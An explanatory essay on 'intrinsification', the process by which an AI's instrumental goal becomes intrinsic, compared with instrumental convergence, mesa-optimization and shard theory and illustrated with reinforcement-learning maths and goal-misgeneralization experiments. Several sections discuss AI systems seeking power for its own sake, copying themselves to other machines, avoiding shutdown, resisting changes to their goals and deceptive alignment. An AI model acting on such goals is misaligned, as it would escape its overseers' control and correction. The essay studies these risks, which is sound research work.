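# Intrinsification in AI compared with instrumental convergence, mesa-optimization and shard theory

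## What intrinsification means and what would count as a case

Intrinsification is the process by which an instrumental goal becomes an intrinsic one. An agent pursues an instrumental goal because it helps to get something else, and an intrinsic goal (also called a "final" or "terminal" goal) for its own sake. For example, a person may at first want money for what it buys and end up wanting the money itself. In AI safety research, intrinsification is one way a system might come to pursue a goal its developers never gave it.

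Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) applied the idea to AI in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a paper for a general audience. It covers intrinsification in a few paragraphs under the heading of goal drift, which is an agent's departure over time from its original goal.

Intrinsification resembles three better-known ideas. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Mesa-optimization occurs when training produces a model that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. Shard theory describes a trained agent in terms of influences on its decisions that past reinforcement produced and certain contexts activate. Behaviour explained by any of these ideas can look like intrinsification from outside, so the definition must be fairly exact to be useful.

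### The 2023 account

Hendrycks and colleagues start with human goals. Someone may want time for a hobby because they enjoy it, or want a painting because it is beautiful. Those are intrinsic goals. Wanting a car is an instrumental goal, because people want cars to get around. Money seems to be instrumental too, since it is useful for what it buys. Nobody begins life wanting money, yet people often come to want more of it with nothing in particular to spend it on.

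They explain that buying something one wants produces a positive reward signal in the brain. People usually have money when this happens, so the brain associates the two. The association strengthens until getting money sets off the reward signal even if the person buys nothing. They cite brain studies in support. Much earlier, the psychologist Gordon Allport had described human motives that become independent of their origins, under the name functional autonomy.

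The idea extends to AI by analogy with reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system tries things, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat what earned it. Certain conditions will often be present when such a system achieves its goal, and the system might come to seek them out even though that was not its original aim. *Rogue AIs*, a page on the website of Hendrycks's later textbook, gives a one-sentence version in which the system seeks the conditions "regardless of the original goals".

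Hendrycks and colleagues apply the idea to power. Power is useful for almost any task, so an agent may seek it as a means. If the agent repeatedly found that more power went along with finishing its task and scoring well, it could come to seek power for its own sake. It would then seek control more generally, rather than only the kinds that help with its task. *AI Goals Forecast*, part of the near-future scenario AI 2027, describes how training could similarly leave the fictional system Agent-3 with goals such as knowledge, power or resources, which went along with reward in training but do not maximise reward in new settings.

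Hendrycks and colleagues suggest this rather than demonstrate it. They call the section on goal drift "the most speculative" and report no AI system that has intrinsified anything. The argument also has two gaps. First, many things coincide with an agent's success, and the account does not specify which of them would become goals. Second, in the story about money, the brain's reward signal changes by coming to respond to money. In reinforcement learning, the reward normally comes from a program outside the agent, and that program does not start rewarding new things because the agent has grown used to them. If an AI system intrinsifies a goal, the change must be in what the system has learned.

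### What the training update strengthens

The part that learns is the policy: the rule, here a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to what it does. For each situation $s$ and each available action $a$, the policy gives a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. After each action the agent receives a reward, which may well be zero. The return $G_t$ adds up the rewards that follow the action at step $t$, and counts later ones for less:

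$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$, the discount, is a number between 0 and 1. The basic policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, lets the agent play through an episode, works out the return after each action, and then changes the weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, G_t \, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The last term is the direction to move the weights that makes the action just taken more probable in that situation. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. So the update strengthens each action in proportion to the return that followed it. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the effect as raising the probability of actions "correlated with high return". The same rule applies to language models, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

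Take an agent in a room with a key and a locked chest. It picks up the key, takes a step to the chest and opens it. Opening the chest earns a reward of 1 and nothing else earns anything. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the return is 1 for opening the chest, 0.9 for the step towards it, and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for picking up the key. The update credits the pickup with 0.81, although keys never earn a reward. For a very small policy, which holds one adjustable score each for "take the key" and "leave it", converts the scores to probabilities with the usual softmax function and starts at even odds, a learning rate of 0.1 would move the probability of taking the key from 0.50 to about 0.52. Many such episodes make it close to certain. (The version of the formula in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also discounts each update by how late in the episode the action came. The pickup comes first and keeps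 its 0.81; the two later actions then come out at 0.81 as well.)

The update for the pickup depends on the situation, the action and the number 0.81, but not on where the 0.81 came from. If another game gave a reward of 0.81 immediately for taking a key and nothing for opening a chest, the update for the pickup would be exactly the same, even though taking the key is a means in the first game and is what the reward is for in the second.

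Averaging over many episodes weeds out accidents, but it does not separate useful means from ends. If the agent happens to spin round on its way to the chest, the spin gets credit in that episode too. But episodes without a spin go at least as well, so spinning gains nothing in the long run. Taking the key, however, raises the return wherever there is a locked chest. Training can separate what contributes to reward from what merely came along with it, but a useful means contributes to reward, as an end does.

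Most practical versions subtract a baseline, usually an estimate of the return the agent can expect from its present situation. If the agent has opened the chest about half the time, the baseline is roughly 0.4 and the pickup gets credit of roughly 0.4 instead of 0.81. Once the agent reliably opens the chest, the credit falls to zero and the habit stays as it is. The same estimate is about 0.9 when the agent has the key in hand. That value is a forecast of reward, and further training would lower it if chests stopped giving reward, so it doesn't show that the agent wants keys for their own sake.

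None of this shows that the agent ends up with keys as an intrinsic goal. The network may well have learned to take keys only when there is a locked chest. If every training room contains a locked chest, that policy earns the same reward as taking every key. Adding rooms with a key and no chest may not settle the question either. Taking the key there brings a return of zero, so the basic update is also zero, and training doesn't discourage the habit unless taking useless keys lowers the agent's return. We therefore need experiments to find out what the network does with a useless key, and researchers have trained agents on a similar keys-and-chests game.

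### Three conditions for a case

Saying that a network "pursues" something need not commit anyone to a view about its inner life. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, rely on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance: one treats a complex system as an agent with goals because doing so gives useful predictions of its behaviour, and makes no claim about its internal states. On that reading, a system has intrinsified a goal if all of the following hold:

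1. The agent first pursued the goal as a means to something else.
2. It goes on pursuing the goal when this no longer serves the original end.
3. It is still able to pursue the original end.

The history matters because an agent can pursue strange things without any means having turned into an end. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an agent that OpenAI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It found a spot where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly, and scored highly without finishing the race. The game awarded points directly for hitting targets, so the agent had no need to value them as a route to anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues class this as proxy gaming, separately from intrinsification.

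The example of the keys shows that "first pursued as a means" is ambiguous. On a weak reading, training only has to have strengthened the behaviour because it led to reward. On a strong reading, the agent must at some stage have treated keys as a means, taking them when they would open something and leaving them when they would not. Only the strong reading describes a change in the agent's goals. If the agent grabbed every key from the start, no means has become an end. Evidence of the change would be a saved copy of the network from earlier in training that ignores useless keys, and a later copy that collects them.

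The money example given by Hendrycks and colleagues does not quite establish continued pursuit. A person who saves with nothing specific to buy may just be prudent, since money stays useful. A miser who will not spend even on things they badly want is a better case. The corresponding test for the agent with the key is a room where the only chest is already open. Fetching the key there is stronger evidence if it takes time or reduces the agent's reward.

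Even then, the agent may be mistaken about its task. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) warn that language-model agents may mistake an instrumental goal, such as a thorough literature review within a research project, for their primary one. An agent that keeps polishing the review because it has misread the assignment has a false belief about its task, but its goals may not have changed. Better information should correct a false belief but leave a changed goal in place. Menon and colleagues saw something like this in a simulated stock-trading task. GPT-5-mini often fell short of its assigned goal under one prompt, but met it consistently once the prompt stated that the whole budget, including stocks it already held, had to serve that goal.

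The requirement that the agent can still pursue the original end rules out breakdown. An agent that collects keys but has lost the ability to open chests may only be repeating what remains of its routine. To check, one can put the same network in front of a locked chest and see whether it opens the chest. The agent may still want the original end, just as the person who has come to want money still wants the things money buys. Arike and colleagues use a stricter wording, in which the system adopts the instrumental goal as "a permanent objective" and drifts away from its original one. The 2023 definition seems the better basis for a test, because no experiment of finite length can show that a goal is permanent.

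An example in the 2023 paper shows how strict the conditions are. In another OpenAI experiment, agents playing hide-and-seek learned to build shelters from objects around them, although the hiders received reward only for evading the seekers. Hendrycks and colleagues present building shelters as an instrumental goal, and it is only that. To make a case for intrinsification, someone would have to put the hiders in an arena without seekers, penalize building, and find that they still built shelters.

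### Where the change might occur

Intrinsification can happen most straightforwardly in the weights during training. That is where credit reaches the key, and every copy of the finished model will have any disposition that results. It is also the easiest place to investigate, because developers can save the network at intervals and compare how the saved versions behave.

A second possibility is that the weights change through learning after deployment. Hendrycks and colleagues have this in mind when they say that goals can drift if agents continually adapt instead of being essentially "fixed" after training. They expect such adaptation because systems will need it to keep improving. But the mechanism they describe does not require it, since an agent could intrinsify a goal during training and never learn anything afterwards. They also count the creation of new systems with different designs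 and datasets as adaptation, but a successor trained from scratch may have different goals from its predecessor without any goal having changed from a means to an end. Learning after deployment does mean that developers no longer choose the situations in which the agent finds its means rewarded.

The change might also occur while the weights stay fixed, within one long context (the running text of a language-model agent's instructions and everything that has happened since). Arike and colleagues tested for what they call early indicators of intrinsification in this setting. Their agent managed a simulated stock portfolio with the goal of minimising carbon emissions. It was told to maximise profit first, as an intermediate step, and to return to emissions once the fund had reached a certain size. Several models kept favouring the profitable stocks after that point, and the tendency was stronger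 the longer the profit phase had lasted.

This is probably not intrinsification in the 2023 sense, because the means came from an instruction and no reward arrived during the run to build an association with it. Arike and colleagues attribute the drift mainly to pattern-matching, in which the model continues the behaviour that fills its context, though they consider some of their evidence for this only suggestive. In one variation, they emptied the context at the end of the profit phase but kept the portfolio and the original instructions. Drift then no longer grew with the length of that phase. A change in the weights would have survived emptying the context, so an experimenter who wants to claim such a change has to show that the effect survives too.

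## Telling it apart from instrumental convergence, mesa-optimization and shard theory

Any of the three better-known ideas could explain why an agent gathers keys, money or computing power. They differ on whether the agent would keep gathering those things once they stopped being useful.

### Instrumental convergence

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that remain unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include protecting themselves from harm and acquiring resources. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors, so it develops subgoals of getting more of both.

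In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom gave the instrumental convergence thesis its usual form: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because these would improve their chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that people can sometimes resist through willpower. Filing a tax return helps people with almost anything else they want, but nobody has a drive to file one. An intrinsified goal would be closer to a drive in the ordinary sense.

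A planner of the kind Bostrom describes values a means only for what it expects the means to add to its final goal. If $U$ measures how well things turn out by the standard of that goal, the value of getting a means $m$ is

$$V(m) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid m] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{not } m]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value. Suppose that opening a chest is worth 1 and fetching the key costs 0.1. The key is worth 0.9 when the chest is locked. When the chest is already open, the key is worth −0.1 and the agent leaves it alone. It makes no difference how often keys were useful in the past, except as evidence about whether they will be useful again.

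Such a planner also has a reason to resist intrinsification. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has reason to prevent changes to them. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity and applies it only to final goals, since an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns more. If a planner foresaw that it would come to want money for its own sake, it would expect its future self to waste effort on money and would try to stop the change.

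One exception is an agent that deliberately turns a means into an end. An agent can lose good deals because its partners cannot trust it to keep its word. It could then make honouring its commitments a final goal and let others verify the change. It would have first valued keeping its word for the deals this brought, but would now do so even when it no longer benefited it. This fits the definition of intrinsification, although the agent gets there by calculation rather than association. Bostrom also mentions agents that simplify their goals to save storage, and Omohundro allows for exceptional systems that will want to modify their utility functions.

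The argument about resistance applies to an agent that can see the change coming and act to prevent it. In ordinary training, the changes come from weight updates, which the agent does not control. Instrumental convergence is therefore a reason to expect an ideal planner to avoid intrinsification, but only a weak reason to expect a trained network to do so.

### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put part of the thesis into mathematics. They used Markov decision processes, which are models of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions, and in which a reward function gives each state a number. They define the power of a state $s$ as roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions $R$:

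$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from $s$, and $\gamma$ is the discount. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent gets that reward just for being in $s$. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where it can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, because the agent can choose the better of the two.

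Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. They define "most" by taking a reward function, listing every way of shuffling its rewards among the states, and counting the shuffled versions for which each action is optimal. For example, suppose an agent can end up permanently in any of three states, one of which is shutdown, and the rewards are 0, 1 and 3. There are six ways to assign these rewards, and only two put the 3 on shutdown. In the other four, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids shutdown.

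The proof covers optimal policies in finite environments. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, and they only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. A later chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies.

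The reward function stays fixed throughout the 2021 proof, so power is only a means to reward. The agent keeps its options open because one of them may be the best, and it gives up the others once it reaches that one. For example, if the only reward is in the shutdown state, an optimal agent goes straight to shutdown.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that these theorems fall short of what the case for catastrophic risk requires. A means can help with many goals without many agents pursuing it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if able to get away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. The case for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad finds little argument linking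 that claim to what Turner and colleagues prove about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines designers replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. Dreamland now offers the most options, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. If agents would go, designers have an easy remedy for power-seeking. If a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, counting options is a poor guide to what agents do. Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, so shuffled versions of those values are weak evidence of how it will behave unless there is reason to think training could easily have produced them.

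This last objection seems right, and intrinsification could matter here because it is a claim about how training gives an agent its values, which the theorems leave out. If it happens with power, it would be a reason to expect agents to want power, and not only for reward functions to favour it. It would not settle how much power they would want or what they would give up for it, since many people like money for its own sake but never steal to get it.

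Thorstad accepts that a simple agent in a game with keys and chests may develop an intrinsic goal of collecting keys, but considers this unlikely in a language model, which can explain why collecting useless keys is a mistake. That explanation shows that the model knows the keys are useless, but the model could still have an intrinsic goal of collecting them, just as a miser hoards money while knowing that hoarded money buys nothing.

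### Mesa-optimization

Mesa-optimization concerns what a trained network does internally. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. Training is itself a search through possible network weights, and its criterion is the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return. If training finds a network that runs its own search, that network is a mesa-optimizer and its criterion is the mesa-objective. Programmers specify the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever happened to produce good performance in training.

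A mesa-objective can therefore agree with the base objective on the training data and differ from it elsewhere. One way this can happen is proxy alignment, in which the network pursues a proxy for the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate two kinds with a cleaning robot:

- In side-effect alignment, pursuing the mesa-objective raises the base objective as a result. A robot that wants to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible leaves clean floors behind. Given the chance, it will scatter the dust again so that it can go on sweeping.
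- In instrumental alignment, the network pursues the base objective as a means to its mesa-objective. A robot that wants dust in its vacuum cleaner will clean floors while floors are the easiest source of dust. It will vacuum the soil in a potted plant if that works better.

An intrinsified means is a case of side-effect alignment, not instrumental alignment, though the names may suggest otherwise. The agent pursues the former means as an end and achieves the original end as a side effect. In instrumental alignment, the agent pursues the base objective as a means to some other goal.

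Another of their examples fits closely. In training, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends only on the lamp. A network that maximises button presses and a network that maximises light will behave identically. The delay does reveal that the reward comes from the lamp, but training selects networks by what they do, and these two do the same thing. (Keys are a less tidy example. An agent that wanted only keys would have no reason to open chests, so its mesa-objective would have to include chests as well, unless the game opened them automatically.)

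Hubinger and colleagues also suggest why training might favour wanting the means directly. Working out each time what leads to the base objective takes computation, which a network that directly wants the useful things can use to plan better. In their comparison with evolution, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. The advantage depends on a fairly stable causal link between the means and the base objective. This partly fills the gap in the 2023 account about which things would become goals, since stable and easily detected causes of success would be better candidates than things that merely happen to be present.

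Mesa-optimization theory is about what a network searches for, while intrinsification is about how something became a goal. A network that had button presses as a goal from the start has not intrinsified them. Intrinsification could also happen without internal search. Through learned responses alone, a network might at first press only buttons that work and later press every button it sees. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioral objective, which is the objective a system appears to pursue based on its behaviour. The three conditions for intrinsification concern behaviour, so a system can meet them without being a mesa-optimizer.

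A mesa-optimizer that has light as its objective and presses the button to get it is in the same position as Bostrom's planner, and it stops pressing if someone disconnects the lamp. Pressing could replace light as its objective only if something changed the weights. Such a change could be good. Hubinger and colleagues worry about deceptive alignment, in which a network pursues the base objective only as a means to a different goal. If that network came to value the base objective for its own sake, this would also be intrinsification, and its developers would presumably welcome it.

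### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner first proposed shard theory as an account of human values. Turner also led the work on the power-seeking theorems. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes their view that human values consist of shards, which are learned influences on decisions. For example, when someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre activates, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to this, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke.

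Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who enjoys juice. As *Shard theory is it true for humans* retells it, the baby eventually learns to grab at the juice pouch and to move around to find it. In Pope and Turner's terms, the baby now has a juice shard. Once activated, the shard "bids" for plans that lead to juice, and other shards may bid for other plans.

On this view, reward shapes the learner, but the learner doesn't have to want it. Turner compares reward to a learning rate that varies from one piece of data to the next. The REINFORCE formula supports the comparison because the return scales each update and the network need not represent it. Turner has since called it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an agent's goals, although the work on the theorems had treated them roughly that way.

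Shard theory leaves more room than the other two theories for a means to become an end. The baby began looking for the pouch because this led to juice, and may now look for it without calculating each time that juice will follow. But a juice shard could also use everything the baby knows about the world and support a search only when the baby expects to find juice. We can't tell which kind of shard it is just from knowing that reinforcement produced it.

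A shard for keys might be active only in rooms that resemble the training rooms, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues expect an agent that has intrinsified power to seek control more generally. *Shard theory is it true for humans* notes that shard theory's emphasis on context resembles what psychologists know about conditioning, but says the theory does not address top-down influences that may make value learning in the human brain less local.

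### Turner's argument about power

In late 2024, Turner used this picture of training to argue that AI agents may come to want power intrinsically. The argument has six premises:

1. People will configure AI systems to carry out tasks autonomously and reliably.
2. This process will reinforce behaviours that complete tasks reliably, and will generalize them.
3. Many tasks involve seeking power.
4. The AI will complete those tasks by seeking power.
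5. Training will therefore repeatedly reinforce the AI's power-seeking actions.
6. The circuits this strengthens probably give priority to gaining power for the AI's own sake, and not just for the user's benefit.

Turner concludes that the AI will likely seek power for itself when it can. Another version of the argument has a weaker sixth premise, and its conclusion is only that there is "a decent chance" of this. In a mild case of power-seeking, an agent might reserve slightly more computing power than it needs. In a dangerous one, it might copy itself to other machines in case something happened to its original weights.

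The first five premises describe how credit reaches a useful means, much as it reaches the key in the locked chest example. The sixth does not follow from them. Turner points out that an agent seeking power for itself and an agent seeking it temporarily for an assigned task would take the same actions, so reinforcing those actions might strengthen either motive. This makes "a decent chance" easier to defend than "likely". Even an AI that gathers power for itself, instead of for its user, has intrinsified power only if it wants power as an end and not just as a means to some other goal.

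Turner predicted that agentic systems would be easier to steer towards seeking power than towards other goals, and that they would seek power in situations unlike their training, but not as part of larger plans to gain power. Turner admitted that these predictions were vague, and expected them to hold for systems built within three years, by late 2027.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that both predictions already seemed true, and that an ordinary instrumental drive would explain them. A flexible agent that faces many kinds of tasks should keep some savings and buy a little extra computing power, as people buy insurance, because these precautions are sometimes useful even though they usually go unused. Gwern added that at some level every agent stops deliberating and acts. A muscle contracts when it gets the signal, without any reasoning, but the movement still serves a purpose. So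 even if some circuits inside the agent push it toward power for its own sake, the agent as a whole may be using those circuits as a means to other goals.

Another commenter passed on a paraphrase of Turner's answer, which was that the agent as a whole wants power, and not because some broader plan calls for it. On this account, the circuits are not little agents with desires.

Gwern is right that the two predictions cannot settle the question, since an agent that sensibly insures itself would fulfil them too. But the two accounts predict different behaviour once power is no longer useful. Suppose an agent can use 3 points to reserve a spare machine, and loses 100 points if it crashes without one. If the chance of a crash is 5%, the spare saves 5 points on average and is worth reserving. Suppose we then move the agent to a system that cannot crash, and check that it understands this. A spare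 still uses 3 points but now saves nothing, so the agent should stop reserving spares if its drive is instrumental, but continue at least some of the time if Turner is right.

One wasted purchase would not show that the agent wanted the spare machine, because gwern also allows that agents follow useful heuristics, and a heuristic may misfire in an unfamiliar setting. A tougher test would remove the agent's usual way of reserving a machine. An agent only following a routine would probably do nothing, while one that wanted the spare would look for another way to get it. Raising the price would show how much it wanted the spare.

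If the agent still paid, that would count against a purely instrumental explanation. It would not by itself distinguish intrinsification from a proxy that training built in at the start, or from a shard that never depended on usefulness. Distinguishing them would again require an earlier copy of the agent that bought spares only when they were worth buying. The table shows what each idea predicts when a means stops serving its end and the agent knows it.

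| Idea | What the agent does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsification | Goes on pursuing the means, even at some cost. An earlier copy would have stopped. | The means has become an end. |
| Instrumental convergence | Stops, unless it expects the means to be useful for something else. | It valued the means only for what the means would bring. |
| Mesa-optimization | Stops if its mesa-objective is the original end. Continues, and looks for new ways to get the means, if its mesa-objective is the means. | Its search follows the mesa-objective, whatever the history of that objective. |
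| Shard theory | May continue in situations that activate the shard, and may stop elsewhere or when other shards outweigh it. | Past reinforcement shaped the shard, and the shard may or may not take usefulness into account. |

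## Testing trained systems for intrinsified goals

Researchers designed most of the relevant experiments to study goal misgeneralization, in which a system trained with a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. The wrong goal is usually a proxy goal, which calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not everywhere. A means to the intended goal that always worked in training can be a proxy goal, so these experiments also partly test for intrinsified goals.

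### The procedure

A full test has five steps:

1. Choose a means that was useful in training but never earned a reward itself.
2. Put the agent in distinguishing situations, in which pursuing the means gives a worse result than pursuing the end.
3. Compare its behaviour with two reference policies, one that gets as much of the means as possible and one that gets as much of the end as possible.
4. Check that the agent is still competent at getting the end.
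5. Repeat the test on copies of the agent from earlier in training, to see whether any of them left the useless means alone.

In a maze with ten keys and three chests, where each key opens one chest, a program that maximises opened chests needs only three keys, while a program that maximises keys collects all ten. If a trained agent makes detours for nine keys, it is behaving more like the program that maximises keys. Only detours should count, because an agent can pick up a key on the way to a chest without going out of its way. The agent should also see the whole maze, since an agent that doesn't know how many chests there are has good reason to carry spare keys.

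Incompetence can look like a strange goal, because an agent that wanders will pick up some useless keys by accident. Langosco, Koch and colleagues propose a formal check in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). For the path $\tau$ that the agent took, they calculate $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, the probability that an agent pursuing some reward function would take that path, averaged over the reward functions it might have. They also calculate $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, the corresponding probability for policies that do not optimise anything. If the agent scores badly but $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, it is competently pursuing a different goal.

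They tried this in a small grid. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was goal-directed when it walked to the place where the goal used to be. The probability was about 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in their video-game experiments they infer the agent's goal from how it plays.

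### Useless keys and useless shields

In one of those games, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Only opening a chest earned a reward, but every key was useful. They then reversed the ratio, so that half the keys were useless. The agents routinely went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed the reward and lowered the discounted return. Occasionally an agent tried to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and left the remaining chests unopened.

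The agents could still navigate and open chests, so this was not a general breakdown. But chasing the inventory display looks like a mistake about what is in the maze, and an agent that makes that mistake may also be wrong about which keys are useful. The paper's main text doesn't give a rate for the behaviour or compare the agents with reference policies. It is also unclear how the behaviour developed, since training never included a useless key and the agents may have grabbed every key from the start. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

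Another of their results, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses to explain goal misgeneralization, fits intrinsification less well. They trained an agent on levels where a coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end anyway. The end was where the coin happened to be during training, not something the agent needed in order to get it.

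In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment in which an agent moves around a grid, earning 1 point for each apple and losing 1 for each collision with a monster. A shield earns no points, but if a monster hits an agent that has one, the monster and the shield both disappear. The best policy is to concentrate on collecting shields while there are monsters and apples afterwards.

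One agent was trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested on episodes of 200 steps. In the longer episodes it often destroyed all the monsters, but it then went on collecting shields at the expense of apples. It still collected some apples, and its behavior fell somewhere between always preferring shields and that of an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this fault. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields at about the rate of an agent that moves at random.

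This counts against the simplest version of the 2023 account, in which a means becomes a goal because it repeatedly goes along with success. Shields also repeatedly helped the agents with 100-step training, yet those agents stopped collecting shields that were no longer useful. The difference seems to depend on whether training included time without monsters. The agent with 25-step training may not have had a new goal. It had hardly ever been without monsters, so it had little chance to learn whether they would come back, and collecting spare shields would be sensible if they did.

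Another experiment by Shah and colleagues shows how to track a tendency during training. They rewarded an agent for chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. At various points in training, they measured how greedily it chopped, on a scale where 0 roughly matched a random policy and 1 matched one that always goes for the trees. The agent started out near random, then cut down almost every tree, and only much later learned to leave the last few standing. This agent had not turned a means into an end, because chopping earned the reward directly.

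The same kind of measurement would work for useless keys. One could train an agent on a mixture of mazes until it leaves useless keys alone, then continue training only on mazes where every key is useful, testing it at intervals. If it began to make detours for useless keys but could still open chests, it would have gone from treating keys as a means to pursuing them even when they serve no purpose.

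### When ordinary training lets a proxy through

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when training can end with a policy that pursues the wrong goal. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, and call a situation distinguishing if some policy that is ideal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return by more than $C$. Such situations make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment. Because training rarely finds the best policy, the researchers assume only that it reaches an average return within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

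Their Theorem 1 states that if $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, at least one policy that training could accept is ideal for the proxy in deployment and loses more than $\beta C$ there. Suppose that 2% of training situations are distinguishing and that training stops within 0.05 of the optimum. A policy devoted to the proxy loses nothing in the other 98% of situations and can never lose more than 1, so its average loss in training is at most

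$$\alpha \times 1 = 0.02 < \varepsilon = 0.05$$

Training may therefore accept it. Now suppose that 90% of situations in deployment are distinguishing and that the policy loses more than 0.5 in each. Its average loss is then more than

$$\beta C = 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$$

The theorem shows that this can happen, not that it is likely. Training could equally produce a policy that pursues the intended goal. Which policy it produces depends on what the network learns more easily, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out. The theorem also applies to any proxy, whether or not it was ever a means to another goal.

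They then built their own version of keys and chests. Ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Under ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed mixture, agents did badly on the distinguishing levels until these made up about 10% of the mixture. About 1% was enough in a different maze, where cheese usually lay on a dish and the agent might go for the dish instead. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% greatly reduced the problem in the coin game. The share of distinguishing levels needed therefore varies considerably between tasks.

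Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried methods that automatically look for levels where the agent has high regret, which is the gap between its return and the best possible return on that level. An agent that gathers useless keys has high regret where chests are scarce, so these methods should choose more such levels. In theory, if training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the policy loses at most $\varepsilon$ under any mixture of levels. In the example above, the loss would be at most 0.05 instead of more than 0.45.

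The results were mixed. The most flexible method, ACCEL, also edits levels to make new ones. It was robust at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels tested, provided it had the exact regret, which required a separate algorithm to solve each maze. When ACCEL had to estimate the best possible return from the agent's best return so far, it did worse on keys and chests than ordinary training. An agent seldom scores well by luck on a level with few chests, so the method underestimated the best possible return there, and therefore the regret. Developers can't calculate the best possible return for most real tasks, so they would face the same problem.

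### Language-model agents

Most tests on language models concern goals given in a prompt. Arike and colleagues ran a stock-trading simulation in which the agent had to maximise profit first and then minimise emissions. They measured drift through actions by comparing the share of its budget the agent invested in low-emission stocks with the share it invested in a run without the profit phase. If the shares were 60% and 80%, the drift score was 0.2. They measured drift through inaction by how much of the profitable stock the agent failed to sell.

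Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through actions in any of 240 runs, even after profit phases of 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes), but it drifted slightly through inaction in the hardest conditions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 steps. Across models, drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through actions. Failing to sell is weaker evidence of a new goal than buying more, since an agent that had adopted profit as a goal should do both.

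To find out why the models drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token. The models mostly drifted much less, so context length was not the main cause. The researchers then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its earlier responses with random text. Drift increased with the number of random responses, and the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to drift most here too. This supports the pattern-matching explanation, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

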